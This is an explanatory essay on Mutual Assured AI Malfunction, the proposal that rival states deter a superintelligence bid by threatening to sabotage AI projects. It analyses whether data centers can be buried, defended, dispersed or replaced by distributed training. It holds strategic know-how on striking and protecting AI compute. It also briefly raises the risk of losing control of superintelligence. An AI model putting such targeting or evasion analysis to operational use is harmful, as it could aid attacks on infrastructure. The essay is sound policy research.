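# Hardening and Dispersing AI Compute: The Challenge to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

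## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction threaten, and why must data centers stay vulnerable?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing in artificial intelligence. A state that tries to gain lasting dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, by anything from covert sabotage to missile strikes. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still destroy it in retaliation.

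*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. McKay noted in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* that his co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. The strategy also called for keeping AI chips out of dangerous hands and building up domestic industry, but the deterrence proposal drew most of the debate.

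The idea of attacking data centers to stop AI predates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recalls a 2023 op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute. Yudkowsky wanted an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to bomb a rogue data center. The plan from Hendrycks and his co-authors can begin without a treaty because its threat rests on rivals' fear of one another.

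### From superintelligence to sabotage

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds it alone can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone's security at risk if it loses control. Both outcomes are bad for rivals, so they have reason to stop a state that is close to building superintelligence, even without knowing which outcome is more likely. If that state foresees this, it may never make the attempt.

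The first branch needs some defense, since states often live with stronger neighbors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would let a state develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including weapons that neutralize a rival's nuclear arsenal. Promises of restraint would not help much. In their example, an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

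Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, breaks the argument into three claims and puts a personal probability on each. Each later claim assumes the ones before it, and the United States stands in as the leader:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China therefore attacks American AI development and sets it back by at least six months (about 60%).
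3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 25%, though the figures are one analyst's judgment. In Delaney's breakdown, protected data centers weaken the third claim, because a country that can keep training its models after the attacks has less reason to back down. Halving that claim's probability would lower the total to about 13%.

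The countries' roles can be reversed. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed from the week of the paper's release, describes a scenario in which China pulls ahead and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. It adds that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, might respond to an American lead in the same way.

### Intelligence recursion

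Most of the fear is about intelligence recursion, which is AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation building the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from AI-assisted research, in which people still direct the work.

Recursion matters because it could turn a short lead into a long one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country would pull decisively ahead, since China was then only about six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that months matter more once research runs at machine speed. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary work. Human oversight would also be weakest during recursion, so even the leader's allies would have reason for alarm.

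Hendrycks has offered recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research, as an example of a red line, an act that triggers a response. The line's usefulness depends on how fast AI advances after a state crosses it. MIRI warns that a recursion might run too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the path from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. The proposal depends on having time for a graduated response, which the slower pace would allow.

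### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe responses. Hendrycks and colleagues start theirs with espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. The second step is covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for bad luck or bad engineering. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by kinetic (physical) attacks, such as missile strikes on data centers. The last step is broader hostilities, in which the threatening state targets things unrelated to AI. A maiming attack is an attack at any step that is meant to disable a rival's AI project.

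According to MIRI, escalating in steps gives the target chances to stop. It also lets the attacker, who cannot know beforehand how well milder measures will work, see their effect before trying harsher ones, and show resolve along the way. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat kinetic attack as a last resort. Delaney extends the list of measures to nuclear weapons and expects China to be much less willing to take each successive step.

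The top rung differs in kind from the ones below it, and the difference is the one the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in 1961 between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), following older literature, defines deterrence as dissuading an adversary from an action on the ground that its costs and risks outweigh its benefits. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail. For example, if an ally has enough anti-tank weapons, an invader may decide that the invasion would not work. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the action succeeds. Economic sanctions, for example, leave the invader holding the territory but make it expensive to hold.

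Either sort of threat must be credible, meaning that the target believes the threatener can and will carry it out. An American threat to defend Taiwan works on Beijing only if Beijing thinks that American forces could defend the island and that a president would send them.

Most steps on the MAIM escalation ladder are forms of denial, since the attacks aim to make the project fail, but broader hostilities are punishment. MIRI regards the move to punishment as a serious step, because theorists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, as long as it nearly guarantees failure.

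### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. A country that suffers a nuclear attack answers it, and the prospect of the answer prevents the attack. MAIM works earlier. The rival acts before the feared capability exists, and nobody need have attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Strategists often keep that word for hitting an enemy who is about to strike, so the closer term is preventive strike, an attack that aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. (The malfunction in the name, incidentally, is the AI project's own. The proposal does not depend on AI systems attacking each other.)

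This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and judged all of them missing or doubtful for AI. Two were certainty about who attacked and a second-strike capability, meaning forces that survive a first attack and can retaliate, such as missile submarines at sea. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of retaliation need these features, but that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot name the saboteur. That seems right, but it does not address another feature on the list, the likelihood that the attack works. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that a developer can rebuild a wrecked data center or move the training elsewhere, and that a determined military project might go underground.

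MAD and MAIM also differ in what they leave exposed. Both rely on mutual vulnerability, meaning each side can disable what the other values and neither can prevent it. Under MAD, cities are vulnerable while governments carefully protect their missiles. Under MAIM, the AI project itself must be vulnerable, even though it is also the source of the power that rivals fear. Hiding submarines therefore strengthens nuclear deterrence, but shielding data centers removes the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

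### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and will do so if frightened enough. They also make the separate, normative claim that states should keep these projects vulnerable.

Descriptions of MAIM differ on whether it already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that AI superpowers are already in this situation, but in their questions and answers they write that it "may soon exist". In the TIME op-ed, it "will become the default regime". Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs forecast and advice, and a defender of the paper, commenting under their essay, granted that it could have been clearer. The commenter read the forecast as resting on fortunate facts, chiefly that frontier AI needs vast concentrations of chips, and the recommendation as meant for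 when those facts change.

Hendrycks and colleagues favor security good enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects, without trying to shut out the most capable states. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses. Delaney, drawing mainly on their paper, says a government that wanted MAIM might put data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people. It might also stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and don't need to use missiles. Inspections and checks on where chips are located would come later. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the arrangement as a temporary one, meant to last some years until it gives way to a regime that states can verify.

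The argument for a government leaving its most valuable data centers exposed is that this reassures rivals. They can wait as long as they know they could still stop the AI project, but if they are about to lose that ability, they have a reason to act at once.

### The dilemma

Governments can protect compute, meaning AI chips and the data centers that house them, from attack in several ways. Hardening makes a site harder to destroy or penetrate, for example by burying it under rock or cutting its computers off from the internet. Dispersal spreads compute over many sites so that no small group of them holds most of it. A company with 100,000 chips might put 10,000 in each of ten towns. Decentralized training uses chips at several distant sites to train one model. The ten sites would be doing this if each worked through a share of the training data and they repeatedly combined what they had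 learned into a single model, but not if each just ran its own copy of a finished chatbot. Reconstitution is recovery after an attack, as when a developer loses one site and resumes from a saved copy on chips it had been using for something else.

A little arithmetic shows what these measures do to the threat. Let V be the value a state places on winning the race, C the cost of trying, p the chance that maiming attacks stop the project, and H any punishment on top. For a state that simply weighs expected gains against costs, the bid is worth making when

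(1 − p) × V > C + H.

If V is 100, C is 10 and attacks succeed 95% of the time, the expected gain is 5, which is less than C, so the state stays out even without extra punishment. If burial and dispersal cut the success rate to 50%, the expected gain rises to 50, and only a punishment greater than 40 will keep the state out. These numbers are invented, but believers in MAIM should expect V to be enormous, since the prize they describe is permanent dominance. With V at 1,000 and no punishment, attacks would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to keep the state out. As MIRI acknowledges, a lower success rate might deter cautious leaders, because states often dislike large gambles even at good odds.

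If compute is hard to destroy, the threat either stops working or has to grow into a larger attack on the AI sites or punishment directed at something else. In the cases that matter most, the target has nuclear weapons. MIRI expects weak denial to push MAIM toward punishment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the same worry about better security, arguing that once frontier projects can resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains and deterrence becomes dangerously unstable. It adds that advances in distributed computing will eventually remove the need for big data centers at the frontier.

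Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state could easily escape Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that frontier data centers are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that defending them would take time and money that a racing state needs for research. They add that a state that defended them anyway would reveal its intentions to its rivals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite view and seek stability by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. The disagreement was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited the original proposal and MIRI's critique as differing views.

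This is partly a dispute about engineering and money, over whether states can protect their compute soon enough to matter. The rest is about how frightened governments behave, and what would happen to deterrence if states could protect their compute.

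## Can frontier AI data centers be buried?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a racing state could protect its data centers in time. They give five reasons:

- A site on the surface cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way.
- An underground site would take three to five times as long to build.
- The total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.
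- Cooling it would be hard.
- Expanding it later would be prohibitively difficult.

These are mostly assertions. The paper does not derive the multiplier or the total, and Hendrycks and Khoja gave no figures when they returned to the subject six months later. But the cooling claim rests on physics that anyone can check, and builders' reports provide a rough test of the other claims.

### What burial adds to the bill

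A frontier data center is very expensive wherever it is built. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the typical capital cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware, mainly chips, accounts for $30 billion of that. Land, buildings, labor, and electrical and cooling equipment make up the other $14 billion. A gigawatt is about the size of today's biggest sites. The top three in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) could supply about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts to their computers in November.

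The most useful estimate of the cost of burial comes from Larry Hall, whose Kansas firm, Survival Condo, sells bunkers. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) reports that Hall says underground space hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as new construction above ground. A concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers.

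Computing hardware costs the same underground as above ground. If burial doubled the other $14 billion, a gigawatt underground would cost $58 billion, about a third more than on the surface. This assumption is more pessimistic than Hall's estimate, because the $14 billion includes cooling and electrical equipment. If burial tripled the $14 billion, the total would be $72 billion.

Estimating from floor space gives a smaller premium. AI racks can each draw more than 100 kilowatts, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, so a gigawatt can power at most about 10,000 of them. Assuming each rack needs 40 square meters, including its share of the aisles, pumps and switchgear, the site needs 400,000 square meters of floor, which would cost about $8.6 billion at Hall's price. Caverns ten meters high with that much floor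 would have a volume of 4 million cubic meters. Tunneling costs vary greatly with the rock, but even at an assumed $3,000 per cubic meter, digging and lining the caverns would cost $12 billion, well under half the price of the computers.

"Several hundred billion dollars" may be about right for a very large underground campus, but a state in the race expects to spend most of that money anyway. Five gigawatts would cost $290 billion underground, at $58 billion per gigawatt, and $220 billion on the surface, so burial would add $70 billion.

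All of this extrapolates from much smaller projects. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) calls data bunkers an expensive, specialized niche. The cheapest facility that Hall's firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, for $45 million. On the floor-space assumption above, it would hold about 125 AI racks and draw 12 or 13 megawatts, so a gigawatt would require about 80 such bunkers. The firm's own designs are small. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* describes them as 200 feet underground, with concrete walls nine feet thick, modeled on Cold War missile silos. No one has shown that costs would stay proportional to floor area in a project 80 times as large, and they might rise faster.

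### Time, and growth in the meantime

Hall expects an underground facility to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for one on the surface. Burial would therefore take from slightly longer to about twice as long, though the underground estimate has no upper limit and most of Hall's clients want facilities smaller than a city block.

The proponents' multiplier of three to five looks more plausible when applied to the fastest builds. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Quartz (2026) reported a projection of 12 months to gigawatt scale for the quickest of them. Three years is three times that projection. But multiplying two years by three to five gives six to ten years, which Hall's estimate does not support. The build times may be slightly too short, because Epoch AI dates each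 milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it.

Delay also costs money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center and found that starting a year late would cost it more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, two extra years would cost a gigawatt site about $10 billion, nearly as much as the $14 billion premium for building it underground. For a government in a race, the lost time would matter more than the lost revenue. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind, and a country that stopped building for three years while it dug would lose a lead that size several times over.

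A government could keep filling surface sites with chips while it dug, because excavation requires concrete and tunneling crews, not chips. It could then install the latest generation of computers underground once the digging was done. The objection about construction time is therefore strong against a state that starts digging when it is close to superintelligence, but much weaker against one that starts several years earlier as a precaution, provided its rivals let the work go on.

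The need to expand is a better reason to doubt that frontier data centers can be buried. A surface campus can add buildings in phases, whereas Hall says that going underground complicates both maintenance and expansion. "Prohibitive" is probably too strong, because a builder can dig new halls next to old ones, and denser chips get more computing out of the same floor. But those chips also need more power and cooling. Vogt and Kollars put ordinary server racks at five to fifteen kilowatts, and tunnels and pipes sized for those would be too small for today's AI racks. They also list planned American campuses of 7.2 and 11 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt cavern begun now would match today's largest site but might be small by the time it opened, around 2030.

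### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A site that draws 1 gigawatt has to get rid of a billion joules every second, or 8.64 × 10¹³ joules a day. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away between 2.26 and 2.45 million joules, depending on its temperature. At the higher figure, the site would need

8.64 × 10¹³ ÷ 2.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 35 million kilograms of water a day.

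That is about 35,000 cubic meters a day. The lower figure gives about 38,000, or roughly fifteen Olympic swimming pools. Vogt and Kollars report that some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day, about 19,000 cubic meters, which is enough to remove half a gigawatt of heat by evaporation. A site with a gigawatt of servers would also need power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch's cost figures imply that these could add nearly half as much again, which would raise evaporation to more than 50,000 cubic meters a day.

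Other methods need less water or none, but they all connect the cavern to the surface. Air that warms by 15°C would have to flow at about 55,000 cubic meters a second. At 10 meters a second, that would require shafts with a combined opening of 5,500 square meters, most of the area of a soccer field. River water that warms by 10°C would have to flow at 24 cubic meters a second.

The surrounding ground can't offset much of the cooling load at this scale, although an opinion piece on CircleID predicts a move underground partly because the earth's stable temperature would do so. Granite conducts heat poorly. If the temperature fell by a full degree with every meter into the rock, the floors and ceilings of a 400,000-square-meter site would lose only two or three megawatts, well under 1% of the total heat. An underground reservoir could absorb the heat for a while, but each day of operation would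 warm almost 700,000 cubic meters of water by 30°C.

Cooling at this scale is still possible. A nuclear power station that generates a gigawatt of electricity sheds about two gigawatts of heat, and engineers have handled that for decades with large, unprotected equipment in the open. An underground data center would also need exposed cooling towers or water intakes, as well as exposed power lines and substations to bring in electricity. Buried military sites have seldom faced this problem. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, for example, sits under a mountain, but its centrifuges give off very little heat by comparison.

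An attacker could therefore stop a buried site without reaching the chips. But the computing hardware, which by Epoch's figures accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a gigawatt site, could all survive. The owner could resume operations as soon as it replaced the damaged pumps, pipes and transformers, so the attacker would have to keep striking to keep the site offline. That would take more weapons and more resolve than destroying an unburied site in a single strike.

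### Protecting a site on the surface

Most data center owners are taking much more modest measures than burial. John Bekisz, a security consultant whom Jones interviewed, says that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". Companies worry more about car bombs and smuggled explosives, so they install blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, fences and vehicle barriers, and some patrol with drones. This kind of armor would help against fragments or a small drone but would do little against a large warhead.

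Spacing the halls apart protects them more, because one explosion then destroys only one hall. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a modeling study of strikes on compute, notes in a footnote that disabling a single site might require separate strikes on several data halls or grid connections. The number of targets is therefore higher than the study's count of sites.

Backup power reduces dependence on the grid. Data centers typically have industrial generators already, but supplying them with fuel becomes a problem in a long outage. At about four kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter of diesel, a gigawatt site would burn 6,000 cubic meters a day, or about 200 tanker loads. A power station on the campus avoids the long transmission line but adds another big target. Vogt and Kollars mention a proposed American campus with a nine-gigawatt station and its own gas pipeline. Spare transformers,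 pumps and cooling units may be better value, since they shorten reconstitution whatever the attacker hits.

That leaves active defense, meaning interceptors and other systems that stop weapons in flight. Jones quotes the analyst Jesse Marks, who argues that AI infrastructure is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long defended. In Marks's view, protecting data centers depends on whether governments extend their existing air defenses to cover them.

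Hypersonic missiles are harder to stop than the drones that have hit data centers in the Gulf, and the proponents are probably right that no defense would stop all of them. But "cannot be defended" is true only if defense means stopping every missile. A defense that stops only some can still make an attack much larger, which matters a good deal for deterrence. For example, an attacker might want a 90% chance of destroying any given hall in a group of ten, spaced so that each requires its own hit. If one hit destroys a hall and missiles never miss, the attacker needs ten missiles when there is no defense. If interceptors stop half the missiles, each hall requires four, or 40 in all. If they stop nine in ten, each hall requires 22, or 220 in all. These interception rates are invented, and the defender would have to afford the interceptors. The defender would also have to protect the halls'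 shared substations and cooling plant equally well, or the attacker could target those instead.

### Who plans to build protected sites?

Other analysts have made proposals similar to Frelinger and Mueller's for a more resilient AI ecosystem. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that the United States conceal, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and build in redundancy, so that nobody can launch a preemptive strike on it. Wildeford and Delaney sketched a harsher version in which the United States would harden its AI projects and also commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. Governments have so far done less than these analysts recommend. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the FBI has increased its outreach to data center owners,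 and that experts told a House subcommittee the federal government must do more to prevent attacks. The Washington Times (2026) describes a push to protect the computing that American forces take into conflict, which is a different problem from protecting a training site.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed specification. SL5 is the highest of five security levels for AI developers and is intended to protect against the most capable states. Its construction rules borrow from the U.S. rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets, and cover perimeter walls, intrusion alarms, access control, soundproofing and stray electronic emissions. How many of the rules apply depends on whether the owner fears only theft or sabotage as well. A building that met them would be very hard to spy on or sneak into, but the rules are not designed to protect it from missiles.

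Jones found that a few companies had recently begun building data centers in nuclear-hardened bunkers. The most ambitious proposal is for a hardened underground data center campus in Israel. BriefGlance's *The New Arms Race*, a weak source, reports that VisionWave Holdings has signed a term sheet for a joint venture to build it, but a term sheet is only an early outline of a deal. None of these projects would put a frontier training cluster underground.

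### Burying only a reserve

A state may not need to bury its frontier data centers. It might leave them in the open and bury a small cluster, with copies of its best models and enough chips to carry on after an attack.

Models are easier to protect than the hardware that runs them. A trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, take up two terabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single drive. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. But running a saved copy still requires working chips.

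How many chips? Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, used a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, as their test of a hidden frontier project. A cluster of that size draws roughly 150 megawatts. (Vogt and Kollars print 150,000 megawatts, evidently meaning kilowatts.) Using the assumptions above, with burial doubling every cost except the computers, such a reserve compares with a full site like this:

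| Underground | 1-gigawatt site | 150-megawatt reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $30 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Everything else | $28 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Floor space | 400,000 m² | 60,000 m² |
| Water evaporated per day | 35,000–38,000 m³ | 5,300–5,700 m³ |
| Diesel per day on backup power | 6,000 m³ | 900 m³ |

A great power could easily spend $8.7 billion and obtain a month's supply of diesel, or 27,000 cubic meters. The floor space equals about a dozen of the 54,000-square-foot bunkers that Hall's firm priced, so an old mine might be large enough. The cooling equipment would still be exposed, but there would be much less of it to duplicate, defend or keep in storage.

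Teague and colleagues' findings on underwater sites also favor building underground. They conclude that power and cooling are manageable at sea, but that large training runs need chip-to-chip connections and hands-on maintenance that are severe obstacles there. Maintenance is easier in a mine, which technicians can enter on foot. Teague and colleagues rate underground and disguised industrial sites as more likely ways to evade a treaty than underwater ones.

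The proponents' objections on cost, time and cooling are therefore much weaker against a reserve. But a reserve would be slow. A training run that takes 100 days on a gigawatt would take nearly two years on 150 megawatts of the same chips, and 150 megawatts is only about 5% of the combined power of the three largest sites. A reserve of that size could finish a run that was almost complete, or keep a limited number of AI researchers working, but it could not keep up the pace of a frontier project on its own.

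Buried facilities might not have to supply most of a country's compute after a strike. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* assumes that a government could give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the country's leading developer, which would stop serving customers and put everything into research. Serving customers had been using 37% of that developer's frontier compute. The paper also predicts that an attack would push the defender's projects into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control. A buried reserve would keep the models safe and the work going during the changeover, while ordinary data centers that the attacker had missed or ignored supplied most of the computing power. How much those data centers could contribute depends on whether chips in many different places can work on one model.

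## Can frontier AI be trained and run across many scattered sites?

The largest developers already train single models across multiple sites, but those sites are big and often close together, with a lot of fiber between them. A state trying to frustrate an attacker would want many smaller sites, hundreds of kilometers apart, that could still train a frontier model fast enough to be useful.

### Why training has favored single sites

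Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate a gradient (the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors) and update the weights before starting the next batch. A frontier run takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more. As Reddy explains in *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026), developers normally keep the chips in one data center because all of them must exchange gradients at every step. Distance slows this exchange because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of fiber, and long-distance links carry much less data than the wiring inside a building.

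How much this matters depends on how the developer divides the work. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, describe how Meta combines several methods, including these:

- Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among chips, which have to swap partial results several times in every layer of the model.
- Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next.
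- Data parallelism gives each group a copy of the model and a different share of the batch, so the groups mainly exchange gradients.

Meta confines tensor parallelism to zones within a building, runs pipelines between zones, and uses data parallelism between buildings, so only 11.3% of the traffic has to leave a building. Tensor parallelism would be impractical over long distances because of signal delay, which more bandwidth would not reduce. If a 100-layer model needed four exchanges per layer and its chips were 1,000 kilometers apart, signals would spend 2 seconds in transit for each small portion of data.

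### Training in lockstep

The simplest way to train across several sites keeps them synchronized at every step:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The developer divides the next batch among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
3. Each site calculates a gradient from its share.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each site applies the same averaged update, so the copies are identical again.

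The result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. Li and colleagues say that in practice they consider only methods that lose no information, because other methods would make the model harder to tune and debug.

Frontier developers already train models synchronously across multiple buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Lockwood reports in *multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini synchronously across multiple sites, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one developer coordinating many sites. NVIDIA has built multi-site training into its standard software, and in a 2025 test it trained a model with 340 billion parameters (weights) across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

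Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need, using about ten times the power of today's largest sites. The run would be split among 23 sites of 300 to 800 megawatts on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, and the model would have 72 trillion parameters. Finishing 1.8 million steps in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds per step, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange of gradients between sites to add no more than 5%, or roughly a quarter of a second. Signals need only 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. But the gradients total 144 terabytes at two bytes each, so sending them in the remaining time would require links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

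Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. That estimate may be too low. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Even $10 billion would be small compared with the $150 billion Epoch AI budgets for the computers.

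Cost is therefore a weak objection to lockstep training. Fragility is a stronger objection, at least for a state that expects an attack, because every site has to wait for all the others at every step. Losing any one of the 23 sites would halt the run until the operators reconfigured it.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets each site work alone for a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. One round goes like this:

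1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives the total change over the H steps.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the old weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site receives the result.

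If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and θₘ for site m's weights at the end, the average change across M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)].

The copies drift apart during the H steps between synchronizations, so this method, unlike lockstep training, is not equivalent to training in one place. Averaging the copies can produce a slightly worse model than training a single model on all the data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps between synchronizations, which cut communication 500-fold with only a small loss of performance.

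For example, a model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a link of 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 5 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every one, the chips sit idle about three-quarters of the time. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the cost is

16 seconds ÷ 500 ≈ 0.03 seconds per step,

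which is less than 1% of the time spent computing.

This example understates the delay. Each site also has to receive the merged result, which can double the exchange time, and faster sites have to wait for the slowest. More important, 500 steps between exchanges may be too many for a serious run. The large runs described below used intervals of 10 to 30 steps. At 30 steps, the exchange adds about 0.5 seconds per step, which is 11% of the computing time.

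The example also leaves out two ways to save a lot of time. Sites can compress their updates, which at 4 bits per number cuts the 16 seconds to 4. They can also send the model a piece at a time while training continues, so that most of the communication adds no time. It is uncertain how much a frontier model's updates could be compressed without harming training. Reddy found in simulation that 5 bits per number did almost no harm to a model with 22,000 parameters, but nobody has measured how many bits are needed late in a language model's training.

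### Training that survives the loss of a site

Ordinary DiLoCo still makes every site wait at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train continuously. A central synchronizer merges updates from whichever learners have sent them, giving more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If a learner drops out, the others keep training, and it can catch up when it returns.

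The Google team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so something broke every minute or so. Conventional training did useful work only 27% of the time, or 58% with software that could continue without the failed chips. Training with eight decoupled learners did useful work 88% of the time.

The team designed the software to handle hardware failures, but it would also keep a run going after an attack on one of its sites. However, the simulated chips fail at random and soon come back, whereas an attacker would destroy whole sites, probably several at once, and they might stay offline for months. The remaining sites could continue training, but more slowly, and the synchronizer would need a backup at another site.

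### The runs of 2025 and 2026

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a real test across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing networks can provide. Two other groups trained models over the ordinary internet. For *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with suitable hardware join, and at least 70 participants came and went. For *Orion-100B*, Cruz split the model itself among chips in different places, using pipeline parallelism with heavy compression. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, is included for comparison.

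| Run | Parameters | Locations | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 participants | 18% of time lost to communication |
| Google's test | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 17 participants on average | 5.5% of time lost to communication |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 5 US data centers | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

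Covenant-72B is the most convincing of the internet runs because it finished. It trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models learned from different data and Llama 2 was already old, but the method clearly produced a competent model. Consilience, an earlier internet run with 40 billion parameters, scored only 24.2% on the same test, about what guessing would achieve.

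Orion-100B shows less than Covenant because its developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. The run provides evidence of training speed but almost none of the quality of a finished model. Pauses for synchronization took up 18% of the time. If the 65% figure excludes these pauses, as it seems to, the overall speed was closer to half that of a normal cluster.

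All of these runs were tiny by frontier standards. Covenant used roughly 140 chips at a time, about as many as two of the racks in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ computing operations, using a standard approximation of six times the parameters times the training tokens. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI found that internet-based training had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A state would not have that problem, because it already controls or can requisition large sites. It can also lay its own fiber and doesn't need to guard against dishonest strangers.

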